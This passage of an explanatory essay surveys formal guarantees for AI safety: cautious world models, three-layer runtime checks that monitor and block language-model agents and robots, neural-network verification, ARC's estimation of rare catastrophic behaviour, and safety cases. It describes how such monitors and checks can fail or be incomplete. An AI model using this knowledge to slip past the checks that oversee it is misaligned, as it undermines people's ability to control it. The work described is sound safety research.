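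The proof is easy, but the guarantee depends on how good the world model is. On a wet floor that halves the braking force, the robot needs two seconds and 2 metres to stop, and a person can walk 4 metres in that time, so the controller would have to start braking when the person is 6 metres away. Dalrymple and colleagues want the model to cover every future effect relevant to the specification and to err on the side of caution where possible, but they do not require it to be a complete model of the world. A cautious model for the robot would assume that the floor is wet everywhere. Designers can also use several world models at once, much as the guardrail of Bengio and colleagues bounds the probability of harm over all sufficiently plausible theories.

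The hardest cases for this programme are AI systems that act through language, software and other people. No simple equation like the one for braking distance predicts what a reader will do with a chatbot's advice. In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out that established methods for blocking unsafe actions require developers to know how the environment can become unsafe, and developers of language-model agents do not know this. They also argue that nobody can list all the ways such an agent might fail.

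Progress so far consists mostly of guarantees for narrow rules. Agent-C uses a logic solver to make sure that a language model's actions follow formal rules about their order. For example, a rule might require the agent to check a customer's identity before issuing a refund. Bensalem and colleagues report that Agent-C followed all its rules in tests with retail and airline tasks. Following the refund rule does not show that the refund is justified or that the customer database is correct.

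Bensalem and colleagues propose three separate checks. In their example, a caregiver asks a robot to visit three rooms. The first check compares the plan with the instructions and policies before the robot collects any sensor data. The second uses sensor data to determine whether the robot may act in the current conditions, and blocks the visit to a room where a medical procedure is under way. The third monitors the robot's movements. A single check at the start could not do all this, because some of the information it would need does not exist yet.

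Each check holds only with some probability. If each holds on 99 percent of tasks, all three hold on at least 97 percent, even if their failures are related. A 97 percent success rate is too low for long use, because it leaves almost no chance of completing 1,000 independent tasks without a failure. A 99 percent chance of doing so would require a failure rate of about one in 100,000 per task. Bensalem and colleagues list estimating such rates under real, changing conditions as an open problem.

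### Proofs and estimates for trained networks

A wrapper such as the speed limiter treats the network inside as a black box. Proving something about the network itself is much harder. Many networks consist of units that pass on a positive input and output zero otherwise. Once we fix which units are active, the network is a linear function, which is easy to analyse. But 300 units have $2^{300}$, or about $2\times10^{90}$, possible patterns of activity.

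The Reluplex algorithm of Katz and colleagues can rule out most of these patterns without examining them one by one, and Yao cites it as promising for specific, bounded problems. In 2017 it proved properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 such units each. Later tools can handle networks with millions of parameters, but they mostly prove that small changes to one particular input don't change the output's category. A large language model can have a trillion parameters, and nobody has a formula that describes all the harmful outputs a proof would have to exclude.

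The Alignment Research Center (ARC) aims to estimate from a network's weights how often the network would behave catastrophically, without waiting for an example. Such an estimate would be weaker than a proof, but testing cannot easily provide it, because a failure that occurs once in a billion inputs will probably not appear in a million tests.

ARC's central conjecture is the *matching sampling principle*. For any network architecture, there should be a method that estimates a network's average output from its weights and, on average over random networks, is at least as accurate as sampling with the same amount of computation. For simple layered networks with random weights, ARC has an algorithm that beats sampling. It starts from the known distribution of the inputs and calculates the mean, spread and further statistics of each layer from those of the layer before.

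ARC explains the difference from sampling with a problem about whole numbers. Each number below $2^{30}$ gets the value +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average. An estimate from a random sample of 1,000 numbers is typically off by about 0.03. If we instead assume that the signs behave like independent coin tosses, the best guess is zero, and the true average should differ from it by only about 0.00003. But this guess could be badly wrong if the signs had some hidden structure.

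Trained networks do have hidden structure, and ARC's work is least complete in dealing with it. ARC hopes to record this structure as training creates it and pass it to the estimator as advice. It concedes that it does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example. It also lacks a finished method for realistic inputs and a precise definition of the behaviour to aim for. Even a successful estimator would give a well-founded estimate rather than a guarantee.

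### What a competent agent must have learned

Some theorems let us infer what an agent knows from what it can do. Richens and colleagues proved in 2025 that if an agent is nearly optimal for a large range of long goals, anyone can recover a model of its environment from its behaviour. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) considers a common kind of agent, which is deterministic and chooses each action from the current state and the goal alone. It shows that unless such an agent is optimal, it cannot meet this condition for goals of every length. However small a fraction of the best possible success rate we choose, the agent falls below that fraction on some goal.

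Small flaws can compound when a goal takes many steps. If an agent succeeds at each step 99 percent as often as the best agent, it achieves a 500-step goal only about 0.7 percent as often.

Lu and colleagues therefore test an agent's knowledge one piece at a time. Suppose an action opens a door with probability 0.73. The examiner asks the agent to try nine times and aim for exactly $r$ or $r+1$ successes, and the agent's first move shows which it has chosen. An optimal agent chooses the higher number up to $r=6$ and the lower number from $r=7$ on. The switch at 7 gives an estimate of $(7+0.5)/10=0.75$, close to the true value.

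In general, let $p$ be the true probability, $\hat p$ the estimate and $n$ the number of attempts, and suppose the agent achieves these goals at least $1-\delta$ times as often as an optimal agent, with $\delta$ below one half. Then

$$|\hat p-p|\le\frac{1}{2(n+1)(1-2\delta)}+\frac{\delta}{1-2\delta}\,p(1-p).$$

With 99 attempts and $\delta=0.05$, the error for the door is at most about 0.017. The theorem assumes a finite, fully observable environment with no traps. The certification algorithm also needs the true probability as an input, so it can only check the agent's model against something the examiner already knows. An agent with an accurate model of the door may still open it for a bad reason.

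Safe behaviour may also be harder to carry over to new tasks than competence is. In *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) study machines that obey linear equations, where each task has its own quadratic cost. They define a safe controller as one that performs best under the worst disturbances of a limited total size. They measure how much the best controller can change when the task changes slightly, and prove that under some technical conditions this sensitivity can be arbitrarily greater with the safety requirement than without it. For example, a change of 0.01 in the task can change the controller by up to 0.5 if the sensitivity is 50, compared with 0.02 if it is 2.

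Slutzky and colleagues also ran experiments, because high sensitivity alone does not prove that a learner will fail on new tasks. They trained agents to imitate safe and unsafe teachers in simulated drone flight and in customer-management tasks for a language model. The agents imitated both teachers about equally well on the training tasks, but on new tasks they imitated the safe teacher less accurately than the unsafe one. Safety may therefore carry over from training tasks to new ones less reliably than competence does.

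### When proofs become cheap

Finding proofs used to be one of the main difficulties with all these methods, and AI is removing it. In November 2026 a proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared, found with the help of AI. The hypothesis implies that averages like the one in ARC's example shrink almost as fast as they would for random signs. A small program can check every step of a proof, so people do not have to trust the AI that found it. Moser and colleagues published versions of their three main theorems for one such checker, Lean.

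Making proofs easier to produce would help most where people already have a good specification. A developer could ask for a proof with every change to a program, and a Gödel machine could find useful rewrites much sooner. But proving the warehouse robot safe in seconds would not help an AI find out whether the floor is wet.

Specifications can also be wrong in ways that are easy to miss. Suppose a developer asks for a sorting program with a proof that its output is always in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, and the proof is valid. The developer also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input. Two conditions are enough to define sorting, but nobody knows how many it would take to define harmless advice. Even if an AI writes both the specification and the proof, people still have to check whether the specification describes what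 they want.

Frontier developers do not yet rely on such proofs for their models. The safety cases that OpenAI introduced in 2026 are arguments from evidence. Evidence can support a claim that a system rarely fails, but the amount required grows quickly as the claimed failure rate falls. To show with 95 percent confidence that a system fails less than once in 100,000 tasks, a developer needs about 300,000 independent tests without a failure, under conditions like those in which people will use the system.
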